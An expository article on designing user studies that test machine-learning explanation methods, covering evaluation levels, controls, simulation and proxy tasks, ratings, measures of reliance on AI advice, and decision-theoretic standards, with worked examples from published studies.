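# Experimental design standards for user studies of interpretability methods

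## What a user study of explanations tests

A machine learning model turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a diagnosis, using rules it learned from many examples. In most modern models, these rules take the form of millions of numbers that people cannot understand by reading them. Interpretability methods try to make the model's behaviour understandable. The field that develops them is also called explainable AI, or XAI. An explanation is whatever the method shows a person about the model. A user study is an experiment in which people use explanations while researchers measure their performance, judgements or ratings.

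In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". On that definition, a test of interpretability has to account for human understanding at some point.

### One review, explained three ways

Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, reads restaurant reviews and predicts their ratings from one to five stars. For the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," it predicts four stars. The review comes from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of restaurant reviews for testing explanation methods, where its human rating is also four stars.

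A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP are two well-known attribution methods. For example, "excellent" might get a high positive score, "rude" a negative one and "and" a score close to zero. The reader would see the words highlighted in stronger or weaker colours. On an image, the scores form a heatmap.

A concept-based explanation uses ideas that a person would name. *CEBaB* has four (food, service, ambiance and noise), and an explanation might be that bad service lowered a review's predicted rating by one star. Abraham and colleagues define the effect of service on a review as *f(x′)* − *f(x)*, where *f* is the classifier's output, *x* is the original review, and *x′* is the same review with only the service changed. They paid people to write the changed reviews, so they could compare each method's estimate with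 the actual change in output. Most of the methods they tried did no better than a simple baseline, which used another real review with the right combination of concepts in place of *x′*.

A counterfactual explanation shows the reader a changed input that gets a different output. For this review it could be "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter", with a prediction of five stars.

### Why computed scores are not enough

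Developers mostly check explanations by calculation, without any readers. They most often check faithfulness (also called correctness or fidelity), which is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model's output. A common check is to delete the words with the highest attribution scores and run the classifier again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes two versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top-scoring features, which should be large for a good attribution. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those features, which should be small. Counterfactuals have their own measures, such as sparsity (how many features changed) and proximity (how far the new input is from the old one).

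To help someone, an explanation has to match the model, and then the person has to notice the relevant part, read it correctly and draw the right conclusion. The deletion test measures only whether the explanation matches the model.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the correctness of explanations affects people's ability to predict an AI's decisions. The 200 participants saw a series of wavy curves and predicted which of two classes an AI would assign to each. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew its rule exactly. It classified each curve by whether a short stretch somewhere in it held a peak or a valley. One group saw heatmaps that marked exactly the right stretch, while for three other groups the overlap with the right stretch was 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without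 it. Guessing would give 50% correct.

Average accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps, then 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% as the overlap fell. Faithfulness matters, since people scored close to chance with the two worst heatmaps. But even with fully correct heatmaps, some people did very well while others stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 could describe the pattern the AI used. The study did not establish whether increasing the overlap from 85% to 100% makes any difference. Baer and colleagues chose meaningless curves so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Readers of restaurant reviews have plenty of relevant knowledge, so the exact percentages should not be expected to apply to them.

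Less controlled studies of real explanation methods have found similar results. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had people classify images with a model's help and found that automatic scores for the attributions correlated poorly with the joint accuracy of the people and the model. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports that faithfulness scores were poor predictors of usefulness across three datasets. As Baer and colleagues point out, the methods in such comparisons differ in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness.

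*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compares 167 people's ratings of 85 explanations with seven computed measures. The correlations were generally weak and varied by dataset, and combining several measures did not reliably help. With only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations. The result is still informative, because a measure good enough to replace human raters should correlate strongly with their ratings. However, the ratings record what people think of an explanation, which is different from what they can do with it.

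### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels according to who takes part and what they do.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses a formal property, such as faithfulness or brevity, as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it when earlier human experiments have already validated the type of model or explanation, when a method is still immature, or when experiments on people would be unethical. It can support the claim that one method has more of the property than another. Most of the field does no evaluation beyond this kind. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that 0.7% of papers test with people.

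*Human-grounded* evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) simplified the task heavily in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, telling participants that a machine learning system had studied the food preferences of aliens. Each participant saw a situation (such as snow), a set of rules describing what one alien likes, and a list of recommended ingredients, and had to decide whether the recommendation was good. A second version replaced ingredients with medicines and kept the same logical structure. The researchers used aliens so that participants would not rely on their own tastes or medical knowledge. They wrote the rules themselves, which let them vary one feature at a time, such as the number of lines, the number of newly defined concepts or how often a term was repeated. More lines and more new concepts slowed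 participants down a lot, while repeated terms had much less effect.

Findings like these support general claims about which explanations people can follow. They are weaker evidence about a doctor checking a prescription, because the doctor has the medical knowledge that the alien setting excluded.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation in the work it is meant for, with the people who do that work. For example, researchers might give doctors explanations and measure whether their diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include experiments in which domain experts do a shortened or partial version of their job. As a baseline, they suggest measuring how much explanations written by humans help other people do the same task. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence that an explanation is useful, and it is the most expensive kind to run.

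For the restaurant classifier, the three levels could be a deletion test, an experiment in which crowdworkers predict the classifier's ratings, and a trial in which the staff of a review website use it to find complaints. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that the claim of the research should match the type of evaluation. A deletion test, for example, cannot show that explanations help the staff find more complaints. If the staff do no better with explanations, the trial alone cannot show whether the explanations misdescribed the classifier or the staff misread them, so the other two tests are still useful.

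### The parts of an experiment

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with a review classifier much like the one above. Participants read beer reviews and decided whether each was mostly positive or negative.

The *conditions* are the versions of the experiment that the researchers compare. In one, participants worked alone. In another, they also saw the classifier's answer and its confidence as a percentage. A further condition added an explanation, in which LIME highlighted the words that counted most towards the answer, and the study tested other kinds of explanation as well. The *no-explanation control* is the condition with the classifier's answer and confidence but no highlighted words, because it differs from the explanation condition only in lacking the explanation.

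*Random assignment* means assigning participants to conditions by chance. If participants chose their own condition, more careful readers might prefer the highlighted version, and their higher accuracy would look like a benefit of the highlighting. With random assignment, the groups differ at the outset only by chance, and statistical tests can estimate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term *internal validity* for whether the condition caused the observed difference. *External validity* concerns which other people, tasks and settings the result applies to.

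The *items* are the cases that participants judge, here 50 reviews. Bansal and colleagues left out ambiguous reviews and picked a set on which the classifier was right 84% of the time, close to people's accuracy when working alone. Every condition used the same reviews in the same order, so no group had an easier set. The *outcome* is what the researchers measure, here the share of reviews a participant judged correctly.

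The study is meant to estimate the *effect* of the explanation. Each participant has two possible scores, *Y*(1) with the explanation and *Y*(0) without it, and the effect on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). We can observe only one of these scores, because nobody can do the same task for the first time twice. With random assignment, however, the explanation group's average score minus the control group's is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. For the beer reviews, this estimate was 0.88 − 0.89, or about minus one percentage point, a difference that chance could explain (p = .24).

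Bansal and colleagues used a *between-subjects* design, in which each participant sees one condition. In a *within-subjects* design, each participant goes through all of them. This needs fewer people because each serves as their own comparison, so it suits studies of experts who are hard to recruit. The drawback is that what participants learn in one condition can affect how they behave in the next. Someone who has spent 25 reviews looking at highlighted words may keep looking for those words after the highlighting is gone, so the control condition no longer fully shows how people work without it. Varying the order of the conditions spreads this effect across them but doesn't remove it.

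Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that slightly more than 55% used between-subjects designs, around 30% within-subjects and about 15% mixed. *CoAX* (2026) used a mixed design. Each participant saw only one type of explanation, so that learning from one type would not carry over to another, but predicted the AI's decisions with and without the explanation.

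### How one poor choice changes the result

The table shows what Bansal and colleagues would have seen if they had left out the no-explanation control and compared the explanation group only with people working alone. It also includes results from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), in which Lai and Tan asked crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews.

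| What participants saw | Beer reviews: accuracy (Bansal and colleagues) | Hotel reviews: accuracy (Lai and Tan) |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 82% | 51.1% |
| Review and model's answer | 89% (with confidence) | 61.9% |
| Review, model's answer and highlighted words | 88% (with confidence) | 72.5% |

Without the middle row, explanations would appear to raise accuracy by six points in the beer experiment. The middle row shows that this gain came from the classifier's answer and confidence, and that the highlighting added nothing measurable. In the hotel experiment, without the same row, the highlighting would appear to add 21.4 points when it added 10.6. Even the 10.6-point gain needs careful interpretation, because the hotel model was right 87% of the time, far more often than the participants. Anything that made people follow the model more would therefore raise their accuracy, and highlighting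 random words also made them follow it more.

Testing the wrong people can produce a sound result that doesn't apply to the intended users. Crowdworkers were a reasonable choice for the beer reviews, because anyone can judge whether a review is positive. But suppose a brewery wants the highlighted words for its quality team, who search reviews for signs of a spoiled batch. To them, "sour" may be a warning in a review of one beer and praise in a review of another, and they may use the highlighting in ways crowdworkers wouldn't. The experiment would still give a sound estimate of the effect on crowdworkers, because random assignment makes the groups in a study similar to each other, but it wouldn't make those groups similar to the quality team.

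The choice of participants could matter a good deal. In the hotel study, Lai and Tan's participants were practically guessing when they worked alone, so they had a lot to gain from any help. Professional fraud investigators might start from a higher score and gain less, or might spot more of the model's mistakes and gain more, and an experiment on crowdworkers would not show which. Suh and colleagues found many papers that had tested explanations on college students when the intended users were cybersecurity experts, pilots or doctors.

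## Choosing the task and the measure of success

In the beer-review experiment, participants judged the reviews themselves and scored a point for each correct judgement. Bansal and colleagues could instead have asked them to predict the classifier's answers, or to rate the highlighting. These tasks test different claims, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

| Task | What the participant sees | What the participant does | What counts as success |
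|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | A new input | Predicts the model's output | The prediction matches the model's output, right or wrong |
| Predicting after a change | An input, the model's output for it, and an altered version | Predicts the output for the altered version | The prediction matches the model's new output |
| Deciding with the model's help | A case and the model's recommendation | Makes the decision | The decision is correct |
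| Finding a fault | Outputs from one or more models | Picks the better model or describes what is wrong | The answer matches a fault that the researchers know about |
| Rating | An explanation | Scores it for clarity, trust or helpfulness | A high average rating |

### Predicting what the model will do

A model has high simulatability if people can predict its outputs. In *forward simulation*, participants predict the model's output for a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, researchers alter an input and participants predict the model's output for the altered version. Some studies, such as *Rules or Weights?* (2026), reverse the second task and ask participants to find a change that produces a different output.

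Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test on two datasets. One held excerpts from movie reviews, which a neural network classified as positive or negative. The other held records of individuals, which a network classified by whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five explanation methods:

- LIME gave weights to the most important words or attributes.
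- Anchor gave a short rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same output very likely.
- Prototype showed the most similar known case.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of edits that ends with a different output.
- Composite combined the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then restudied the same 16 examples, this time with explanations, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw each input with its true label and the model's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input. The second round added an explanation of the original output. In both tests, the change in accuracy between rounds is the estimated effect of the explanations. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in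 computer science or statistics. Some took a second test, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

Hase and Bansal followed four design rules, and each prevents a particular error.

The study kept the explained examples separate from the test inputs. LIME's display includes an estimate of the model's output, so a participant who saw it beside a test input could simply read the answer from it. Three earlier studies had used the same inputs for explanation and testing.

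People learn something about a model just by seeing what it does, so one study measured a baseline with unexplained examples. Before seeing any explanations, participants already predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for income records, where guessing would give 50%. Without the baseline, the researchers would have credited that learning to the explanations.

Hase and Bansal chose inputs on which the model was wrong half the time. The review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so on an ordinary sample a person could score about 81% by giving each review's true sentiment and ignoring the model. On the balanced sample, that strategy would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the alterations changed the output, so always answering "no change" would also score 50%.

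Finally, they required participants to make a prediction for every input. Suppose an explanation is the rule that the model classifies reviews containing "superb" as positive. If participants could skip inputs, they might answer only for the few reviews with that word and get nearly all of them right. The rule would look excellent, although it doesn't help with the other reviews.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two group the same responses by test.

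| Method | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant (p = .014 and p = .032). With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one such result by chance if no method worked. The confidence intervals extend roughly 8 to 13 points on either side of each estimate, so the study cannot rule out useful effects for most of the methods.

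In one example, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as its rule. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes. The rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so participants could not use it to predict that the output would become negative. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

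The design also has weaknesses. Everyone did the round without explanations first, and no group repeated the test without them, so practice could account for part of any gain. Separating the explained examples from the test inputs makes the forward test partly a test of memory, and some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned.

The choice of alterations also affects how much explanations appear to help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used a similar two-round design to test explanations that language models write of their own answers. Participants saw a question such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" with the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a variant, such as one about a sports car. Explanations improved people's predictions. When Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models, the size of the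 gain depended heavily on how they altered the question. For variants that added background facts, the stronger model already predicted 63% of answers correctly without an explanation, which left less room for improvement.

### Editing the input

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues argued that predicting a model's output is too hard after only a few examples, and added a task that gives credit for partial understanding. Their 173 crowdworkers guessed whether a classifier would label a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the experience described. They could see the classifier's output update as they typed. Explanations appeared only on training reviews. A test review followed every two training reviews, so participants had less to remember.

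None of the explanations improved prediction, but they differed in how much they helped participants edit reviews to lower the classifier's confidence. When the classifier was BERT, a neural language model, the control group, which saw no explanations, lowered its confidence on test reviews by an average of 9.2 points, and the LIME group lowered it by 6.1. Another group saw explanations from a much simpler model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT, including a list of the 40 words that counted most towards either class. This group lowered confidence by 23.6 points and reversed the classification of 32% of reviews, compared with 12% in the control group.

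Yet the group with the word list correctly predicted only 56% of BERT's outputs, compared with 57% for the control group. A person needs to know only a few influential words to fool the classifier, but has to weigh all the words in the review together to predict its output. The editing result therefore supports the claim that the list helps people manipulate the classifier, but not that it gives them a general understanding of how BERT classifies reviews.

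### Finding a model's fault

Developers often want explanations so they can tell a good model from a faulty one. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) trained two models to detect trains and buses in photographs. For one, they deliberately mislabelled the training data, so it learned to detect cars, vans and trucks instead. The 43 participants, all with some machine learning experience, studied 32 examples and then chose which model was more likely to be right about new images. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's output.

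Some participants saw heatmaps from two standard methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM. Others saw an "oracle" heatmap, which the researchers drew using simple rules. In the first task, the difference between the two models' oracle heatmaps always pointed to the right answer. Participants without heatmaps chose correctly 67.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for those who had the oracle throughout, a difference that chance could explain. No heatmap produced a significant improvement on either task.

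An oracle condition is useful because it estimates the most that a type of explanation could achieve. If the oracle had helped and GradCAM had not, the problem would probably have been what GradCAM highlighted. Since neither measurably helped, the participants may not have known how to use any heatmap. The study was also small, with about six people in each of its seven groups, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of eight points.

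Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe how the models differed. Five of the twelve participants with the oracle (about 42%) mentioned the faulty model's errors on cars and other vehicles, compared with one of the six without heatmaps (17%). These samples are small, but the result suggests that a person may notice a fault and still fail to use it when choosing between models.

### Deciding with the model's help

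All of these tasks require participants to think about the model. A doctor using a diagnostic tool, however, is trying to get the diagnosis right and can ignore the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from a proxy task carry over to decisions.

The study used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. One type of explanation showed four meals that the AI had categorised as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 crowdworkers saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 crowdworkers judged the fat content themselves: 18 worked alone, 19 saw the AI's recommendation,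 and 65 saw the recommendation with each type of explanation in turn.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: participants who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: participants who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

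Explanations helped overall. Participants were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with a recommendation, and 74% with both a recommendation and an explanation. But a designer relying on the proxy task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which type of explanation people prefer. The designer also could not have told that explanations showing similar meals would help people catch the AI's errors, because the explanation types tied on accuracy in the proxy task.

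Buçinca and colleagues think the cause is mental effort. Participants must study the explanation to do the proxy task, but in the decision task they can just accept the recommendation. In a small follow-up, 11 people did the decision task while saying their thoughts aloud, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task, which fits this account. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay attention, so thinking aloud, a standard way to study how people use software, can itself change the result.

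The reversal in preferences is the best-supported finding, and Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with the same main results. The evidence on accuracy is more limited, because overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanation types in either task, and the difference when the AI's recommendation was wrong rests on about three items per participant for each type. The explanations also differed slightly between the tasks, since only those in the decision task stated the AI's recommendation. The study shows that a proxy task can mislead, but it tested only one pair of explanation types in one setting, so it cannot show how often this happens.

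### When a proxy task is good enough

Buçinca and colleagues accept that realistic experiments take a lot of time and money and could slow the field. Chen and Talwalkar, who ran a study with fraud analysts, report that the analysts had to take time away from their normal work to participate. For their next project, on matching submitted papers to reviewers, they began with a proxy task designed with an expert on peer review. They recommend using cheap tests to narrow down the candidates before testing the rest on real users.

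Proxy tasks also isolate one mechanism, which can help explain why a realistic trial found no benefit. A simulation test makes people use the explanations, so it can show whether they learn anything about the model from them.

This defence works when the claim is about what people can learn from an explanation, or when predicting the model's behaviour is part of the real job. An engineer deciding whether a train detector will work with a dirty camera is doing much the same thing as Im and colleagues' participants did with blurred images. The defence is much weaker when researchers use a proxy to choose explanations for people who are free to ignore them.

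A proxy can remove the wrong candidates even when used only as a first filter. Arora and colleagues' word list would have failed a prediction test, although it was the best aid for editing. A filter is safer if it requires people to use the explanation as they would in the real job. Researchers can check the filter by running both tasks on a few methods and seeing whether the methods rank in the same order.

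### What ratings can show

Ratings are even easier to collect, but they have predicted performance poorly. Hase and Bansal asked participants to score explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Composite explanations were among the highest rated, yet they produced no clear gain in accuracy. For movie reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so a strong relationship is unlikely, though a weak one is possible.

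In the meal experiment, most people preferred the ingredient lists, even though the lists made them worse at catching errors. Similarly, Chen and Talwalkar report that most participants in the paper-matching task who saw highlights from standard explanation methods thought the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions than people without them. People can even be as satisfied with a placebo explanation as with a real one.

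Ratings are still the right measure for some claims. People's own reports are direct evidence of whether they would choose to use a tool or find it tiring. Buçinca and colleagues recommend ratings as a complement to performance measures.

### Separating trust from warranted trust

Trust is an attitude, usually measured by questionnaire, while reliance is what people do with a model's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may trust a system without assessing its advice, or have to rely on one they do not trust. More trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, meaning that people accept the model's correct outputs and reject its incorrect ones.

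Measuring reliance requires both the share of correct outputs that people accept, *c*, and the share of incorrect outputs that they accept, *w*. Overreliance is *w*, and underreliance, the rejection of correct outputs, is 1 − *c*. An explanation that helps people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones widens the gap between *c* and *w*, while one that is merely persuasive raises both together.

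An overall acceptance rate can hide overreliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists as one criterion for excessive reliance that people accept outputs more often than the system is right. Suppose a model is right on 75 of 100 items, and a participant accepts 50 of its correct outputs and all 25 of its incorrect ones. The acceptance rate is 75%, equal to the model's accuracy, so reliance is not excessive by this criterion, even though the participant caught no errors.

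Overall scores can also rise just because participants follow a mostly correct model more often, as in Lai and Tan's hotel experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser was right on 75% of items. The share of responses that followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice rose from 61.8% with the plainest interface to 66.9% with the richest. But when responses to correct and incorrect advice were scored separately, the results showed that participants were no better at telling the two apart.

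Acceptance is also ambiguous, because a participant who agrees with the model might have given the same answer without it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this criticism of simple agreement measures. The usual solution is to ask for an answer before showing the model's output and then allow a revision. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did so. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that use the first answer:

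- *Relative AI reliance* = switches to correct advice ÷ all items where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* = correct answers kept ÷ all items where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a participant first answers ten items incorrectly where the AI is right, then switches to the AI's answer on seven. Their relative AI reliance is 0.7. If the same participant first answers five items correctly where the AI is wrong, and keeps three of those answers, their relative self-reliance is 0.6.

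Acceptance of correct advice and resistance to wrong advice can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that participants switched to correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they were feature-based. But participants who saw examples were also less likely to keep a correct answer against wrong advice than those who saw no explanation. The meal experiment, where examples helped people resist wrong recommendations, may therefore not generalise.

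Asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's can change how they decide. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made more accurate final decisions when they had to commit to an answer first. If the real tool shows its recommendation immediately, a study that asks for a first answer may underestimate overreliance.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) dealt with the ambiguity differently, by using problems that most participants could not solve. The participants were high school graduates, and the problems came from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from a language model, four correct and four incorrect, and judged whether each answer was right.

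The study had five conditions with 25 people in each. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The study defines *false trust* as the share of answers judged correct that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted (*c*) | Wrong answers accepted (*w*) | False trust | Rated helpful |
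|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not fully support this. The gap between acceptance of correct answers (*c*) and acceptance of wrong ones (*w*) was 6 points with no explanation, 16 with the one-sided argument, and 21 with either the trace or the two-sided argument. The trace raised *c* by about 15 points and left *w* unchanged. False trust was highest with no explanation.

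The one-sided argument was the only explanation that increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points, while the two-sided version reduced it by about seven. Each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could explain either difference. Participants also rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, even though a different model wrote it after the answer was given.

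False trust also depends on how often the model is right. If *a* is the model's accuracy, then

false trust = (1 − *a*)*w* ÷ [*ac* + (1 − *a*)*w*].

With the reasoning trace and the model's 50% accuracy in the study, this gives false trust of 41.9%. If the model were right 90% of the time and people accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust would fall to 7.4%, even though people would be no better at spotting wrong answers. Comparing false trust between studies therefore also requires *c*, *w* and the model's accuracy.

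## Defining the decision and the gain an explanation could bring

To conclude that people relied on a model too much, researchers need a standard for how much those people should have relied on it. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) judge a decision by whether it had the best expected result, given the information the person had. The outcome alone is not enough to judge by, because a sensible decision can turn out badly. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home when the forecast gives a 2% chance of rain has decided well even if it rains. Researchers can use the same theory to estimate how much an explanation could help before they test it on anyone.

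### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman and colleagues use the example of a study in which participants decide whether to book flights, with help from an AI that predicts delays. A decision problem has five parts:

- The *state*, *θ*, is what the participant doesn't know when deciding, here whether the flight will be late.
- The *signal*, *v*, is what the participant sees, here the flight's details and the AI's prediction.
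- The *prior*, *p*(*θ*), is the probability of each state before the participant sees the signal, here the share of flights that are late.
- The *actions* are the possible responses, here to book or not to book.
- The *scoring rule*, *S*(*a*, *θ*), gives the score for action *a* when the state is *θ*.

The signal helps because some signals are more common with one state than with the other. If *π*(*v*, *θ*) is the probability that signal *v* and state *θ* occur together, an ideal reasoner who sees *v* gives each state the probability

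*q*(*θ*) = *π*(*v*, *θ*) ÷ Σ *π*(*v*, *θ′*),

where the sum covers all the possible states. The best action is the one with the highest expected score:

*a*\* = argmax over *a* of Σ *q*(*θ*) *S*(*a*, *θ*).

In one version of the example, booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late. Not booking scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is late. If *q* is the probability that the flight is late, the expected score is 0.5 − 1.5*q* for booking and 1.3*q* − 0.5 for not booking, so the participant should book when *q* is below about 36%.

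Now suppose the AI correctly identifies 80% of late flights and 80% of on-time flights, and it predicts that a flight will be late. If half of all flights are late, the probability that this one is late is 80%, and the participant should not book. If one flight in ten is late, the probability is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, and the participant should book despite the prediction.

### What participants need to know

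Participants who don't know the prior cannot tell which of these situations they are in. Hullman and colleagues imagine researchers who ask 500 people to consider 20 flights each and tell them that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are late. People who see explanations follow wrong predictions more often than people who don't, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But one participant might assume that a tenth of flights are late and another that half are. Both could reason perfectly and still answer differently, so the researchers cannot call either biased.

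Measured overreliance is not necessarily a mistake. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a participant has no other evidence, the best policy is to accept every prediction, including the 20% that are wrong.

The scoring rule matters for the same reason. A participant who thinks both kinds of error are equally bad will book a flight with a 40% chance of being late. Researchers using the rule above would mark that decision as wrong, even though they never told the participant that booking a late flight was the worse error.

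Hullman and colleagues accept that when participants lack this information, a randomised experiment can still show that an explanation changed their accuracy. However, it cannot show that their decisions were flawed. When participants do have the information, researchers can look for the cause of a poor score. Participants may have started from the wrong prior, misread the signal, drawn the wrong conclusion from it, chosen a poor action or misunderstood the instructions.

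Some researchers leave these details out to make the task more realistic, since people at work use their own knowledge and goals. Hullman and colleagues reply that people's goals in an experiment differ from their goals at work, so leaving participants to guess at the task doesn't make their behaviour more realistic. But giving participants full information isn't enough to make a task worth studying. In one of their examples, an experiment on election forecasts, participants choose whether to vote in a simulated election, but their vote doesn't affect the result. If the researchers add a cost for voting and explain everything, the best action is never to vote, and they learn little about real voters.

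### How many studies told participants enough

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, most of them published between 2018 and 2021. Seven fell outside the standard because they asked about things like whether a decision seemed fair. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Ten of these (26%) gave participants enough information to work out the best action, seven in every condition and three in only some. Four papers didn't report enough detail to tell.

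Bansal and colleagues' study of beer reviews met the standard, Lai and Tan's hotel-review study met it in some conditions, and Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment did not. The differences between conditions in the meal experiment are still valid, but they don't establish that participants decided badly given what they knew.

The exact share depends on how the reviewers coded the studies. Hullman's blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), about an earlier version of the review, gives 6 of 35 from a sample of the same size. Two reviewers divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, so many studies probably had only one coder. They also counted flat pay as a clear scoring rule, although it rewards every answer equally. The coding table lists flat pay for two of the ten studies that passed, so a stricter reading would leave eight.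 If all four unclear papers had passed, the total would be 14 of 39, still a minority.

### Three values of an explanation

A study that finds no benefit from an explanation leaves open whether the explanation was poor or the task gave it no chance to help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities by comparing people with an ideal reasoner, who knows how signals and states go together and always chooses the best action. They use four quantities:

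- *R*(∅) is the ideal reasoner's expected score with only the prior.
- *R*(*X*) is its expected score when it also sees the material, such as the text of a review.
- *R*(*H*) is its expected score when it sees only the answers that people gave without an explanation.
- *B* is the average score that people actually achieve.

Suppose participants sort customer messages into complaints and other messages, and 60% are complaints. Always guessing "complaint" gives 60% accuracy. An ideal reasoner who reads the messages would reach 80%, because some are too vague to classify. Participants without explanations reach 77%, and the ideal reasoner could do no better if it saw only their answers.

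| Value of the explanation | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) | 80 − 60 = 20 points |
| Human-complementary | *R*(*X*) − *R*(*H*) | 80 − 77 = 3 points |
| Behavioural | *B* with explanation − *B* without | Unknown until the study is run |

This task is a weaker test of explanations than its theoretical value of 20 points suggests, because people already get 17 of those points on their own. Even a perfect explanation could add only three, and one that closed a third of the gap would add one point.

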